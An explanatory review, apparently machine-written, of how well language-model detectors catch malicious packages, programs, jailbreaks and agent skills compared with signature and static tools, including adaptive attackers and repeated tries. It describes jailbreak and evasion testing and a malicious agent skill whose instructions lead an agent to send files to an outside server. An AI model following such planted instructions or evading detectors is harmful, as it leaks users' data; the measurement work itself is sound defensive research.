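# How much language-model detectors catch, compared with signatures, when attackers adapt

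## What recall measures, and what makes an attacker adaptive

Malware detection, phishing detection and jailbreak detection all involve deciding whether an item from an unknown sender is harmful before anyone runs it or acts on it. The item may be a program, an email that imitates a bank to obtain a password (phishing), or a prompt written to make a language model give an answer it was trained to refuse (a jailbreak). Defenders long did most of this work with fixed patterns and hand-written rules. More recently, they have also begun using large language models to judge these items. Developers of AI agents similarly use language models to read what an agent does and flag misconduct, so measurements from the older fields are relevant to that use too.

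Papers on new detectors often report that the detectors catch at least 90% of malicious items. How useful that figure is depends on how many harmless items the detector also flags, whether anyone altered the malicious items to evade it, and which items the percentage counts.

### The families of detector

A harmless package helps to tell the families apart. *MalGuard* (2025) presents a detector for PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. The detector flagged a prank package named "crazy-thursday", which starts processes on the user's computer to display "Crazy Thursday" messages but does no damage.

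A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a byte string, a regular expression or a rule in the pattern language YARA, whose presence marks an item as malicious. The words "Crazy Thursday" could serve as a signature for the prank. This signature would match every exact copy with very little computation but miss a version that said "Crazy Friday".

Static analysis inspects code or text without running it, and can check for more than fixed strings. A simple static rule would report that the package starts a process. A more detailed one would trace how data flows through the code and find no path from the user's private files to the network.

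A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which measurable features are associated with malicious code. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for Python packages that counts, among other things, how often the code uses each of 215 security-related functions. The list includes functions that start processes, so the prank might well score high.

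In a language-model detector, a language model reads the item and returns a verdict or a score. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two that work on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI. SocketAI, a prompted detector, queries a general-purpose model in three rounds and directs it to challenge its own conclusions. IntelGuard adds retrieval from a knowledge base distilled from more than 8,000 threat reports, and asks the model whether the code's behaviour fits the package's stated purpose. A package that declares itself a prank should do well on that question. A third type is the fine-tuned detector, whose developers train a model further on labelled examples. This type can be hard to separate from trained classifiers. For example, Guo and colleagues class Cerebro, which is built on the small language model BERT, as machine learning,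 while Montaruli and colleagues describe it as a fine-tuned language model.

Runtime analysis runs the item in an isolated environment and classifies it by its behavior. For the prank, it would record some new processes and a message on the screen. The drawback is that it requires running untrusted code.

All the families face what Guo and colleagues call the gap between capability and intent. The same function call can start a routine build script or open a back door for an intruder, and it is impossible to tell which from the call alone.

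No detector can close that gap without error for every possible program. Cohen proved this for viruses in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), and a journal version appeared as *Computer Viruses* (1987). Suppose a procedure D could always determine correctly whether a program is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and infects others only if D labels it "not a virus". D would be wrong either way, because the program infects nothing if labelled a virus and infects others if labelled "not a virus", so D cannot exist. The argument applies to any decision procedure, whether it matches strings or uses a language model, and Cohen extended it to detection by behaviour. It therefore does not show that one family of detectors is better than another, and it does not limit the share of real malware that any of them can catch. *On the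 Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) argues that the impossibility result does not make detection hopeless. Cohen had already suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in return for catching many.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

A defender who accepts some errors needs to measure missed attacks and false alarms separately. Recall, which some papers call the detection rate or true-positive rate, is the share of malicious items that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious.

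A study can measure precision without measuring recall. In *MalGuard*'s field trial, the detector scanned 64,348 newly uploaded packages and raised 144 alarms. Reviewers confirmed 113 of them, a precision of 78%. The detector's recall is unknown because nobody established how many of the other 64,204 packages were malicious.

Most trained classifiers, and some language-model detectors, produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious items but also flags more harmless ones. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so recall is of little use without the false-positive rate.

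Montaruli and colleagues show the trade-off between recall and false positives on real uploads. They ran one trained classifier on 37 days of new PyPI releases, 216 malicious and 91,608 harmless, and reported its results at five limits on the false-positive rate.

| Highest false-positive rate allowed | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96.3% | 27,478 | 0.75% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 9,152 | 2.1% |
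| 1% | 83.3% | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 42.6% | 81 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 35.7% | 35 | 68.8% |

The classifier and the packages are the same in every row. A paper could truthfully report a recall of 96% or of 36%.

Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector can have a high AUROC but poor recall at low false-positive rates. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in the internal signals of a chat model. One of them, applied to Llama 3, had a mean AUROC of 0.962 over twelve families of jailbreak. It caught 74% of the attacks on average with the threshold set for 5% false positives,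 but only 17% with the threshold set for 1%. On Llama 2, the same detector's recall for one family fell sharply, from 100% to 11%, as the false-positive rate fell from 7.6% to 5.4%.

A threshold chosen on one kind of data may also produce a different false-positive rate on another. The usual method is to score a collection of harmless items and put the threshold where, say, 5% of them score above it. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this with tidy, curated instructions and then applied the threshold to prompts from real users, that detector's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back near 5%, but the detector then missed most attacks from some families. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns against a related mistake, tuning the threshold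 on the test items themselves, which makes the reported result better than an operator could expect on new items.

### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are malicious. It does not enter into recall or the false-positive rate, but it has a large effect on precision. If a detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, and h harmless items arrive for each malicious one, then

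precision = r / (r + f × h).

A good language-model detector could realistically have a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. On 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages, Guo and colleagues measured a recall of 93.82% and a precision of 98.24% for IntelGuard, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) estimates that PyPI has 73 harmless packages per malicious one, so h is 73. At that ratio, 74,000 packages would include 1,000 malicious ones, and the detector would flag 940 of these along with 1,095 harmless packages. About 46% of its 2,035 alarms would be real. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages, the same detector would have a precision of 98%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall that many papers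 report as a single figure, shifts with the mix in the same way.

The figure of 73 is itself uncertain. Ryan and colleagues compared the packages on PyPI with the malicious ones that a public collection had recorded over the years, but a scanner checks each day's uploads. In the uploads that Montaruli and colleagues recorded, there were about 424 harmless releases for each malicious one. At that ratio, only 13% of the alarms in the example would be real. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) acknowledges that the true ratio is uncertain. It assumes that 10% of packages are malicious and notes that other work has assumed 1%. Assuming 1% instead of 10% lowers the precision in the example from 87% to 39%, even though the detector is the same.

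When malicious items are rare, better recall hardly improves precision. In the 73-to-1 example, raising recall from 94% to 100% lifts precision from 46% to 48%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 0.15% instead lifts it to about 90%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) reached the same conclusion for systems that watch computer logs for intruders. Its example is a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop looking at them.

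The acceptable false-positive rate depends on who reviews the alarms. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) reports that PyPI's administrators considered even 0.01% too high, while the scanning tools it tested had rates between 15% and 97%. At 0.1%, Montaruli and colleagues' classifier raised about two false alarms a day, which they argue fits within the 20 minutes a week that maintainers can spare. At 0.01%, the same volume of uploads would produce about nine false alarms in 37 days, so the administrators' requirement looks stricter than the workload alone would justify. A company that checks only the packages it uses has far fewer items to scan, so it can set a much lower threshold for raising an alarm.

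### Three grades of test

The discussion so far treats the malicious items as fixed. In practice, an attacker writes them and may rewrite them, and tests differ in how much they account for this.

The mildest test uses a fixed set of items that researchers gathered without regard to the detector. It measures how well the detector handles what is already in circulation. Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, where the attacker submits published jailbreak prompts and has no access to the detector.

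In a harder test, someone alters the items without learning whether the detector flags the results, for example by running malicious code through a standard obfuscation tool or having a language model reword a phishing email. This shows whether the detector depends on surface features that change easily, but not how it performs when an attacker searches for its particular mistakes.

An adaptive attacker knows the detector or can query it, and changes the item until it passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the whole model, including its parameters and internal states. At the next level, the attacker can submit inputs and see the resulting scores. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output, such as "flagged" or "not flagged". Nasr and colleagues set no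 tight limit on computing power at any level because they are testing whether a defence works at all, and they treat the computation needed to break it as a separate question.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the difference between a strong fixed attack and an adaptive one mathematically. The fixed attack uses the single alteration with the highest average success over all items, while the adaptive attack uses the best alteration for each item. Both are scored by their average success. If one alteration gets half of the items past a detector and a second gets the other half past, the best fixed attack succeeds on 50% of items and the adaptive one on 100%. Over the same set of alterations, the adaptive figure is never lower than the fixed one.

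The grade depends on both the items and the detector. If an attacker tunes packages against one detector and a researcher then tests a second detector on them, the packages were altered without feedback from the second detector. Montaruli and colleagues avoided this confusion by generating a separate set of packages against each trained model, guided by that model's confidence score. Their test is therefore adaptive, although they call it obfuscation.

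Arp and colleagues argue that security researchers should usually assume an adaptive attacker. In their review of 30 papers from leading security conferences, more than half failed, at least in part, to assume a suitable attacker. An adaptive test can show that a defence has a real weakness. But as Nasr and colleagues point out, it can't prove that the defence is secure, because a better attacker may succeed where the tested attack failed.

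### Why repeated tries matter

Recall describes a single submission, but an attacker who fails once can often submit again. Suppose a detector catches each try with a probability of 94%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches 20 tries in a row is about 29% (0.94^20), so the attacker has about a 71% chance of getting at least one through. Twelve tries are enough to give the attacker better than even odds. To keep the attacker's chance over 20 tries to 6%, the detector would have to catch 99.7% of single tries.

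Repeated tries on the same item are not independent in practice, because some items are easier to get past a detector than others. A failed try is therefore evidence that the next one will fail too. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by giving each try an unknown probability of success, drawn from a distribution. *The Great Pretender* (2026) likewise treats tries as independent only once each request's own probability is fixed. This variation lowers the 71%. If half of all items can never pass and the other half pass 12% of the time, the average over single tries is still 6%, but only about 46% of items have passed after 20 tries. If 6% of items always pass and the rest never do, the share that has passed after 20 tries is still 6%.

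Feedback, by contrast, can raise the attacker's chance of success above 71%, because an attacker who learns something from each rejection is more likely to succeed on the twentieth try than on the first. The defender may learn too. A mail provider, for example, can block a sender after a few alarms, and the attacker may then never get 20 tries. The simple calculation is mainly useful as a reason to ask how many tries a study allowed and what the attacker saw after each one.

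How a study scores repeated tries matters just as much. The usual rule counts an attack as successful if at least one try succeeds, which suits an attacker who needs to get through only once. *The Great Pretender* also examines a strict rule that requires every try to succeed. For an item that passes half of the time, the success rate over five tries is 97% under the usual rule and 3% under the strict one.

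### What the percentage is a percentage of

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal. It equals one minus recall only when both are counted over the same items. Often they aren't, and studies use at least three different denominators.

- All malicious items. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) defines its detection rate this way, as the share of all jailbreak prompts that it flags either on arrival or once the model has answered. Prompts that would have failed anyway count in full.
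- Items that the detector flagged before alteration. This isolates the effect of the alteration, and leaves out whatever the detector was already missing.
- Attacks that worked. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) computes recall over jailbreaks that human labellers judged successful or partly successful. The evaluators it tests are programs that judge whether a jailbreak has worked.

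These measures can give very different results for the same detector, as a hypothetical experiment shows. A detector flags 800 of 1,000 malicious programs. An attacker alters all 1,000, and the detector now flags 400, all of them among the original 800. The changes also break half of the programs, and the detector flags 150 of the 500 that still do harm. Its recall after alteration is 40% over all programs, 50% over those it flagged before, and 30% over those that still work. The attack success rate, which counts programs that both evade detection and do harm, is 350 in 1,000, or 35%. All of these figures are correct, but a reader who compared the 50% from one paper with the 30% from another would wrongly conclude that the detectors differed.

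Whether a jailbreak worked must itself be measured, usually by having another model judge the answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* points out that a judge's false positives inflate the attack success rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 answers that a widely used automatic judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

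The number of tries can also differ within one comparison. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success as a share of 50 requests. In its original set-up, one attack method had a single answer per prompt, while another had five separate searches of up to five rounds each. A follow-up experiment limited both methods to five candidate answers per request. Nasr and colleagues tested each of 12 defences using the procedure from that defence's own paper, so they caution that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

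## Fixed test sets of malicious software packages and programs

Most published recall figures for malicious software come from fixed test sets. The broadest comparison for npm is by Guo and colleagues, who ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages.

The malicious packages came from five academic collections and from public security advisories, and the code often had to be recovered from mirror sites because npm had deleted it. Three experts reviewed 7,787 candidates and discarded 1,367 that were not clearly malicious. The harmless packages are among the most downloaded on npm. Someone would probably have noticed an attack in one of these already, so their labels should be reliable. Popular packages also set off more false alarms than randomly chosen ones, which makes the test of precision harder.

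The table shows seven of the tools, including at least one from each family of detector. The false-positive rates are calculated from recall, precision and the number of packages.

| Detector | Family | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSSGadget | Signatures | 91.56% | 50.41% | 79% |
| GuardDog | Static analysis | 89.92% | 96.99% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Static analysis | 46.14% | 99.76% | 0.1% |
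| Packj (trace mode) | Runtime analysis | 95.47% | 56.82% | 64% |
| SAP (best version) | Trained classifier | 83.52% | 94.47% | 4.3% |
| SocketAI | Language model | 44.41% | 98.21% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with retrieval | 93.82% | 98.24% | 1.5% |

A detector that flagged every package in this set would have a precision of 47%. OSSGadget's precision is only slightly higher, at 50%, so its high recall is of little use. It searches for 133 patterns and matches suspicious words even in comments and README files, which are never executed.

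GuardDog is the conventional baseline. It checks whether data flows from sensitive sources to the network, and it ignores installation scripts on a list of legitimate ones. GENIE also traces data flow, but it raises an alarm only when several kinds of information about the computer reach the same destination. Its alarms are almost always correct, but it misses more than half of the malware.

These overall figures depend on what the malicious packages do. Most of those in the set run shell commands, collect data or send data out. GuardDog caught over 94% of the packages that send data out, but only 27% of those that insert malicious content into web pages. IntelGuard's recall also fell from 98.5% to 62.5% between the same two groups. Both tools would score lower on a set with more of the rarer web-page attacks. The malware was also fairly easy to detect, since about 80% of the packages made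 no attempt at evasion.

### One model, two very different results

SocketAI and IntelGuard both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, but SocketAI missed 3,569 malicious packages and IntelGuard missed about 400. Their recall differed by 49 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues trace SocketAI's misses to three features of its pipeline. Telling the model to challenge its own conclusions often turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The model also gave cautious scores, so real malware fell below the 0.5 threshold. The pipeline also reads only a limited number of files per package and skips the rest.

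IntelGuard first extracts the pieces of code that lead to sensitive operations, such as opening a network connection. For each piece, it retrieves similar malicious code from its knowledge base, along with an expert's explanation of why that code was malicious. The model then uses these examples to classify the piece, and IntelGuard flags the package if any piece is classified as malicious.

Guo and colleagues attribute the whole gap to how each pipeline structures the model's evidence, and they give retrieval most of the credit. Results from the paper that introduced IntelGuard suggest that retrieval explains little of the gap, at least for ordinary npm packages. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) also tested asking a model directly, without retrieved examples. Out of 1,028 malicious npm packages, the direct approach missed 44 (95.7% recall) and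 IntelGuard missed 24 (97.7%). SocketAI's recall on the same packages was 43.6%. The versions did not all use exactly the same models, but asking directly evidently worked far better than SocketAI's three rounds. Retrieval made more difference to the false-positive rate, which was 2.3% without it and 0.2% with it.

SocketAI's instructions can't fully explain its misses on npm either, because in the same paper its recall on 1,000 malicious Python packages was 87.1%, about twice its recall on npm. npm packages must be harder for this pipeline, and one reason may be that 21% of the malicious packages in the larger comparison contain no malicious JavaScript. Their attack is an installation command in the package's manifest, which a pipeline that checks code files one by one could easily miss. Many of SocketAI's misses would still be unexplained.

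The amount of code a model has to read may also affect how much it catches. In *MALTOTAL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on malicious JavaScript projects. The model missed 7 of the 43 whole projects that fitted into its context window, the maximum text it can take in at once. It missed 1 of 50 when the researchers picked out the relevant lines by hand. The benefit was smaller on a much larger set, where their automated detector, MalTotal, had a JavaScript recall of 88.9% when it selected the relevant code and 86.9% when it passed on whole files.

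SocketAI's developers originally compared two GPT models with CodeQL, a static-analysis tool that can trace data flow. In Guo and colleagues' test, SocketAI had slightly lower recall and precision than GENIE, which runs on CodeQL. However, they tested their own reconstruction of SocketAI, built from its published description, and chose GPT-4.1 mini to limit the cost. They acknowledge that the commercial service from Socket, the company behind SocketAI, may perform better. The 44% is best read as a measurement of one way of prompting one small model.

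### Cost, and what a second detector adds

On packages averaging 47 files, GuardDog took 2.6 seconds each and SocketAI 146 seconds, so one machine could scan about 1,400 packages an hour with GuardDog and 24 with SocketAI. Guo, Song and colleagues report that scanning a Python package costs 1.8 cents with IntelGuard, 13.5 cents with SocketAI, and nothing with GuardDog, which needs no paid model. Montaruli and colleagues recorded about 2,500 new PyPI releases a day. At these prices, scanning them all would cost about $45 a day with IntelGuard and $335 with SocketAI. When IntelGuard's developers ran it on PyPI for three months, it cost only 0.16 cents per package. For a large registry, reviewing false alarms is likely to cost more than running the model.

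A union of two detectors flags a package if either one does, and an intersection flags it only if both do. The next table gives Guo and colleagues' results for some pairs. Its last column shows precision recalculated for a stream with 73 harmless packages per malicious one, the ratio used earlier for PyPI.

| Detectors | Rule | Recall | Precision in the test | Precision at 73 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
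| GuardDog | alone | 89.92% | 96.99% | 33% |
| IntelGuard | alone | 93.82% | 98.24% | 46% |
| GuardDog, IntelGuard | either | 97.41% | 96.04% | 27% |
| GuardDog, IntelGuard | both | 86.32% | 99.48% | 75% |
| IntelGuard, MalPacDetector | either | 97.24% | 96.81% | 32% |
| GuardDog, SocketAI | either | 95.14% | 96.45% | 30% |
| Packj (static mode), IntelGuard | both | 92.66% | 98.48% | 50% |

Guo and colleagues recommend the union of IntelGuard and MalPacDetector, a trained classifier, because it has the highest F1 score, which makes sense for a test set in which almost half of the packages are malicious. With 73 benign packages for each malicious one, the same union would raise IntelGuard's recall by 3.4 points but lower its precision from 46% to 32%. Flagging only the packages that both IntelGuard and GuardDog flag would lower recall by 7.5 points and raise precision to 75%, which a registry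 with few reviewers might well prefer.

They also suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which GuardDog scans every package and a language model checks only those GuardDog flags. At 73 to 1, the model would then read about 4% of packages. The model can remove GuardDog's false alarms, but recall can't exceed GuardDog's 89.9% because the model never checks the packages GuardDog misses.

How much a second detector adds depends on whether it misses the same packages as the first. If GuardDog and IntelGuard missed packages independently, flagging every package that either one flagged would catch 99.4% of the malicious ones. It caught 97.4%, because packages that got past one detector were more likely than average to get past the other. IntelGuard caught 94% of all malicious packages but only 74% of those that GuardDog missed. SocketAI caught 44% overall and 52% of those that GuardDog missed. A detector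 that performs poorly on its own can therefore still be useful in combination, provided it raises few false alarms. Packj's static mode raises too many. Combining it with GuardDog in the same way caught 665 more malicious packages but added 6,015 false alarms.

### How far to trust the npm results

The labelling may have favoured the conventional tools. The experts used GuardDog and OSSGadget to find suspicious operations and judged only the code at those places. Malware that neither tool flagged was therefore more likely to be dropped from the set, and only 68 of the 6,420 packages that remained had escaped both. This could have inflated both tools' recall, but GuardDog's would still be 74% even if all 1,367 discarded packages were real malware that it had missed.

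Other features of the study may have favoured IntelGuard. Five of its eight developers, including the lead author, Wenbo Guo, also wrote the comparison. The developers built its knowledge base by looking up packages in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, and collecting the reports that security companies had published about them. Part of the comparison's test set also came from OSV, so IntelGuard may have had access to an expert's explanation of the package it was judging. In their earlier paper, Guo, Song and colleagues kept such packages out of the tests, but the comparison mentions no such step.

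The overlap probably doesn't explain the high recall, since IntelGuard did better, at 97.7%, in the earlier test without it. It also caught 98.75% of malicious Python packages from 2025, which were published after the model's training data ends. A weaker kind of overlap is harder to rule out, because attackers often publish the same code under many names, and the knowledge base may describe a near-copy of a package even when it doesn't describe the package itself. Recognising copies is useful to a registry, but it is weaker evidence of recall on new attacks.

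Zhao and colleagues tested GuardDog and their own language-model detector, MalTotal, on 3,438 malicious and 6,107 harmless npm packages, after removing near-copies. GuardDog had a recall of 84.3% and MalTotal 88.9%, a gap close to the 3.9 points that Guo and colleagues found. The difference in false alarms was much larger than in Guo and colleagues' test. GuardDog's precision was 75.9% and MalTotal's 93.3%, which implies false-positive rates of about 15% and 4%. Because Zhao and colleagues developed MalTotal, their test is a better check on GuardDog's figures than on the claim that language models are better.

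Results for the same conventional tool can vary widely between papers. The next table shows recall, then precision, for three of them and adds a test from *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Tool and registry | Guo, Song and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
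| GuardDog, npm | 92.4%, 96.4% | 84.3%, 75.9% | not tested |
| GuardDog, PyPI | 82.2%, 91.5% | 92.9%, 92.4% | not tested |
| OSSGadget, npm | 89.8%, 54.2% | 66.8%, 68.9% | not tested |
| OSSGadget, PyPI | 87.9%, 51.1% | 9.0%, 48.9% | 91.6%, 53.1% |
| PyPI's own scanner | 99.3%, 51.7% | not tested | 46.0%, 92.6% |

OSSGadget caught 9% of malicious Python packages in one test and 92% in another. PyPI's own scanner, which applies YARA rules, appears to flag almost everything in one column and to be much more selective in the next. The test packages are unlikely to differ enough to explain these gaps. More likely, the researchers used different versions or settings, or counted alarms differently. GuardDog's results vary less, so it is the better baseline for a language-model detector.

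### Which model, which prompt and how much code

While the studies above each build a pipeline around one model, Ryan and colleagues compared 13 models on Python packages, using five prompt styles and up to three settings for output randomness. The mean F1 score ranged from 0.40 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1.

To save money, the test used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, with one file from each. Each malicious package therefore accounts for 10 percentage points of recall, and a detector with a true recall of only 74% would still catch all 10 about one time in twenty. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, since a detector with a true rate of 3.2% would raise no false alarms on the 93 harmless packages about one time in twenty. If there were 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, only 30% of that detector's alarms would be correct, even with perfect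 recall. GPT-4.1's near-perfect score is therefore compatible with ordinary performance at a registry. Repeating the test with other prompts does not reduce this uncertainty, because every run used the same 103 packages.

A sample of this size can still reveal very large differences. Flagging all 103 packages would give an F1 score of 0.18, and most models scored about that when the prompt included a few worked examples, which means they flagged nearly every harmless package. With a plain instruction and no examples, the average F1 score over all models was 0.74. Precision was below 50% in about half of the combinations of model, prompt and setting, while recall was that low in only 1.6% of them. The usual failure was therefore too many false alarms, the opposite of SocketAI's. Qwen-3 Coder caught nothing with one prompt and scored a perfect 1.0 with the same prompt at a higher randomness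 setting. Luck may account for part of that difference, since only 10 packages were malicious, but a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

*Can Small GenAI Language Models Rival Large Language Models in Understanding Application* (Meymani, Jelodar and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless pieces of source code. None of the five models tested is large by current standards, as the biggest has 8 billion parameters. When asked directly, Phi-4-mini caught 91% of the malicious code and flagged 19% of the harmless code, while Mistral-7B caught 66% and flagged 2%. Phi-4-mini has the higher F1 score, 0.87 to 0.79. But if harmless code outnumbered malicious code 73 to 1, about 6% of Phi-4-mini's alarms would be real, compared with about 30% of Mistral-7B's, so a registry would probably prefer Mistral-7B.

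They also got verdicts from the same models through an added classification layer, which they had not trained for the task. Qwen-2.5-Coder's recall was 73% when they asked it in words and 7% when they used this layer. As with SocketAI, how they got the verdict made more difference than which model they used.

Most of Ryan and colleagues' packages were also very short. The harmless ones had at most 260 lines of code, because the researchers chose the shortest that had at least 20. Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 2,134 malicious packages and a set of harmless ones of similar size. Its recall was 91.5% on packages with less than 5 kilobytes of Python code but 57.7% on larger ones, while precision stayed above 96%. Gao and colleagues cut off whatever did not fit into the context window, so the malicious part sometimes never reached the model. A runtime tool that monitors what a package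 does during installation had a recall of 91.7% on the smaller packages and 90.5% on the larger ones. Models with longer context windows should suffer less from truncation, though MalTotal's pilot suggests that irrelevant code can also impair detection when everything fits.

### Compiled programs

Length is a greater problem for compiled programs, which reach the user as machine code. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) used the tool Ghidra to translate Windows programs back into C code, then asked a model whether each was malware. One 187-kilobyte program became 2.5 megabytes of text.

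On programs from 2017, the best of four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 264 of 355 malicious programs, a recall of 74%, and flagged 14% of the harmless ones. Llama 3.3 caught 85% of the malicious programs but also flagged 79% of the harmless ones. These recall figures leave out programs that were too long for the model. If those count as missed, recall across all 428 malicious programs in the collection drops to 62% for Gemini and 48% for Llama. A classifier trained on programs from the same collection caught all the malware in its test, with a precision of 96%.

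Chawla and Prasad then trained Gemini further on 200 of the 2017 programs and tested it on files from 2025.

| Detector | Malicious programs caught, of 120 | Harmless programs flagged, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 101 | 6 |
| Trained classifier | 106 | 4 |

The paper's text reports that the fine-tuned model did best, with an accuracy of 83% against 74% for the classifier, but the paper's own counts give the classifier 88%. The difference between 101 and 106 correct classifications is small enough to be chance, and 28 harmless programs are far too few to compare false-positive rates. The counts do support the conclusion that fine-tuning helped, raising recall from 59% to 84%, but they provide no reason to prefer a language model to a classifier that needs much less computing. The study did not include a signature tool, so it doesn't show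 how either compares with ordinary antivirus software.

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) describes an agent that can use decompilers and other analysis tools and decide what to examine next, rather than reading one long translation. Microsoft reports that the agent achieved a recall of 83% and a precision of 98% on public collections of Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows operate hardware.

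Recall was much lower on a harder set of about 4,000 files. TechRepublic's *Project Ire* reports that the agent caught 26% of the malware, with a precision of 89%. The analyst firm NAND Research puts the false-positive rate at 4%, compared with 2% for the drivers. These figures imply that roughly half of the hard files were malicious, so the agent missed well over a thousand malicious programs.

The 26% is recall on files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify and that would normally have gone to human experts, according to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent that can detect and reverse engineer*. Like the 74% of GuardDog's misses that IntelGuard caught, it measures recall on what other detectors leave behind, so it is not comparable with the recall of a tool that scans everything. Even low recall helps on such files, because an expert would otherwise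 have to analyze them. But an operator who treated the files the agent didn't flag as safe would let through about three quarters of the remaining malware.

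## Fixed test sets of malicious agent skills

An agent skill is a package that an AI agent loads to gain an ability, such as editing presentations. It contains a file of plain-language instructions and often scripts for the agent to run. Anyone can publish one, and ClawHub, a public registry, lists more than 64,000.

A malicious npm package does harm through code or an installation command, but a malicious skill can do harm through its code, its instructions, or only the combination of the two. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a presentation skill that is harmful only in combination. Its instructions tell the agent to run a backup script after each edit, which looks like ordinary caution. The script sends the file to an outside server, which many harmless scripts also do. Two scanners that rely on fixed rules judged the skill harmless. Of five scanners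 that use a language model, two flagged it, and the other three either missed it or gave different verdicts depending on the model.

Skills are a good test of both signatures and language models because a skill's capabilities are a poor guide to whether it is malicious. Many harmless skills also install software, use passwords and give the agent strict orders. A language model can consider what the skill is for, but it also has many chances to raise a false alarm.

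### Attacks verified by running them

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of verified attacks, with 3,944 malicious skills. It also includes 4,000 harmless skills, the most downloaded on ClawHub. The researchers did not test a detector of their own. The lead author, Wenbo Guo, also led the npm comparison.

Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public registries and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model generated the other 3,214, using real harmless skills as cover. The researchers checked each generated candidate by having an agent use it in an isolated container while software logged file, process and network activity. A candidate entered the set if the log showed the intended effect, or if a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave at least 70% confidence that the attack had occurred. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two reviewers then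 checked 300 of these and agreed with every label.

Verification is weaker for attacks contained only in a skill's instructions. These leave little trace in the logs, so the label usually depends on the second model's judgement. A skill also passed verification if the agent noticed the hidden instruction and refused to follow it. The set therefore includes attacks that a language model had already recognised, which may be easier for a language-model detector to catch than attacks that work.

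The table shows nine of the twelve configurations tested. VirusTotal is a Google service that runs files through many antivirus engines. The false-positive rates are calculated from the number of false alarms.

| Scanner | Family | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Signatures | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Static analysis | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco, model off | Static analysis | 35.6% | 9.6% |
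| Sentry, model off | Static analysis | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| SkillScan-Security | Static analysis | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, model on | Static analysis and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry, model on | Static analysis and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |

Only one scanner without a language model caught more than 36% of the malicious skills, and it flagged most of the harmless ones too. Three of the four configurations with a model caught over 85%, but also flagged 16% to 37% of the harmless skills. LLM Guard, a 2023 tool for screening prompts, did poorly on both measures, so using a language model doesn't guarantee a good result.

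Scanners made for software packages worked poorly on agent skills. GuardDog caught 90% of malicious npm packages but only 15% of malicious skills. OSSGadget caught 97% of malicious skills but also flagged 90% of harmless ones.

Recall also depends on where the harm lies. The next table covers the generated skills.

| Scanner | Code | Instructions | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, model off | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |
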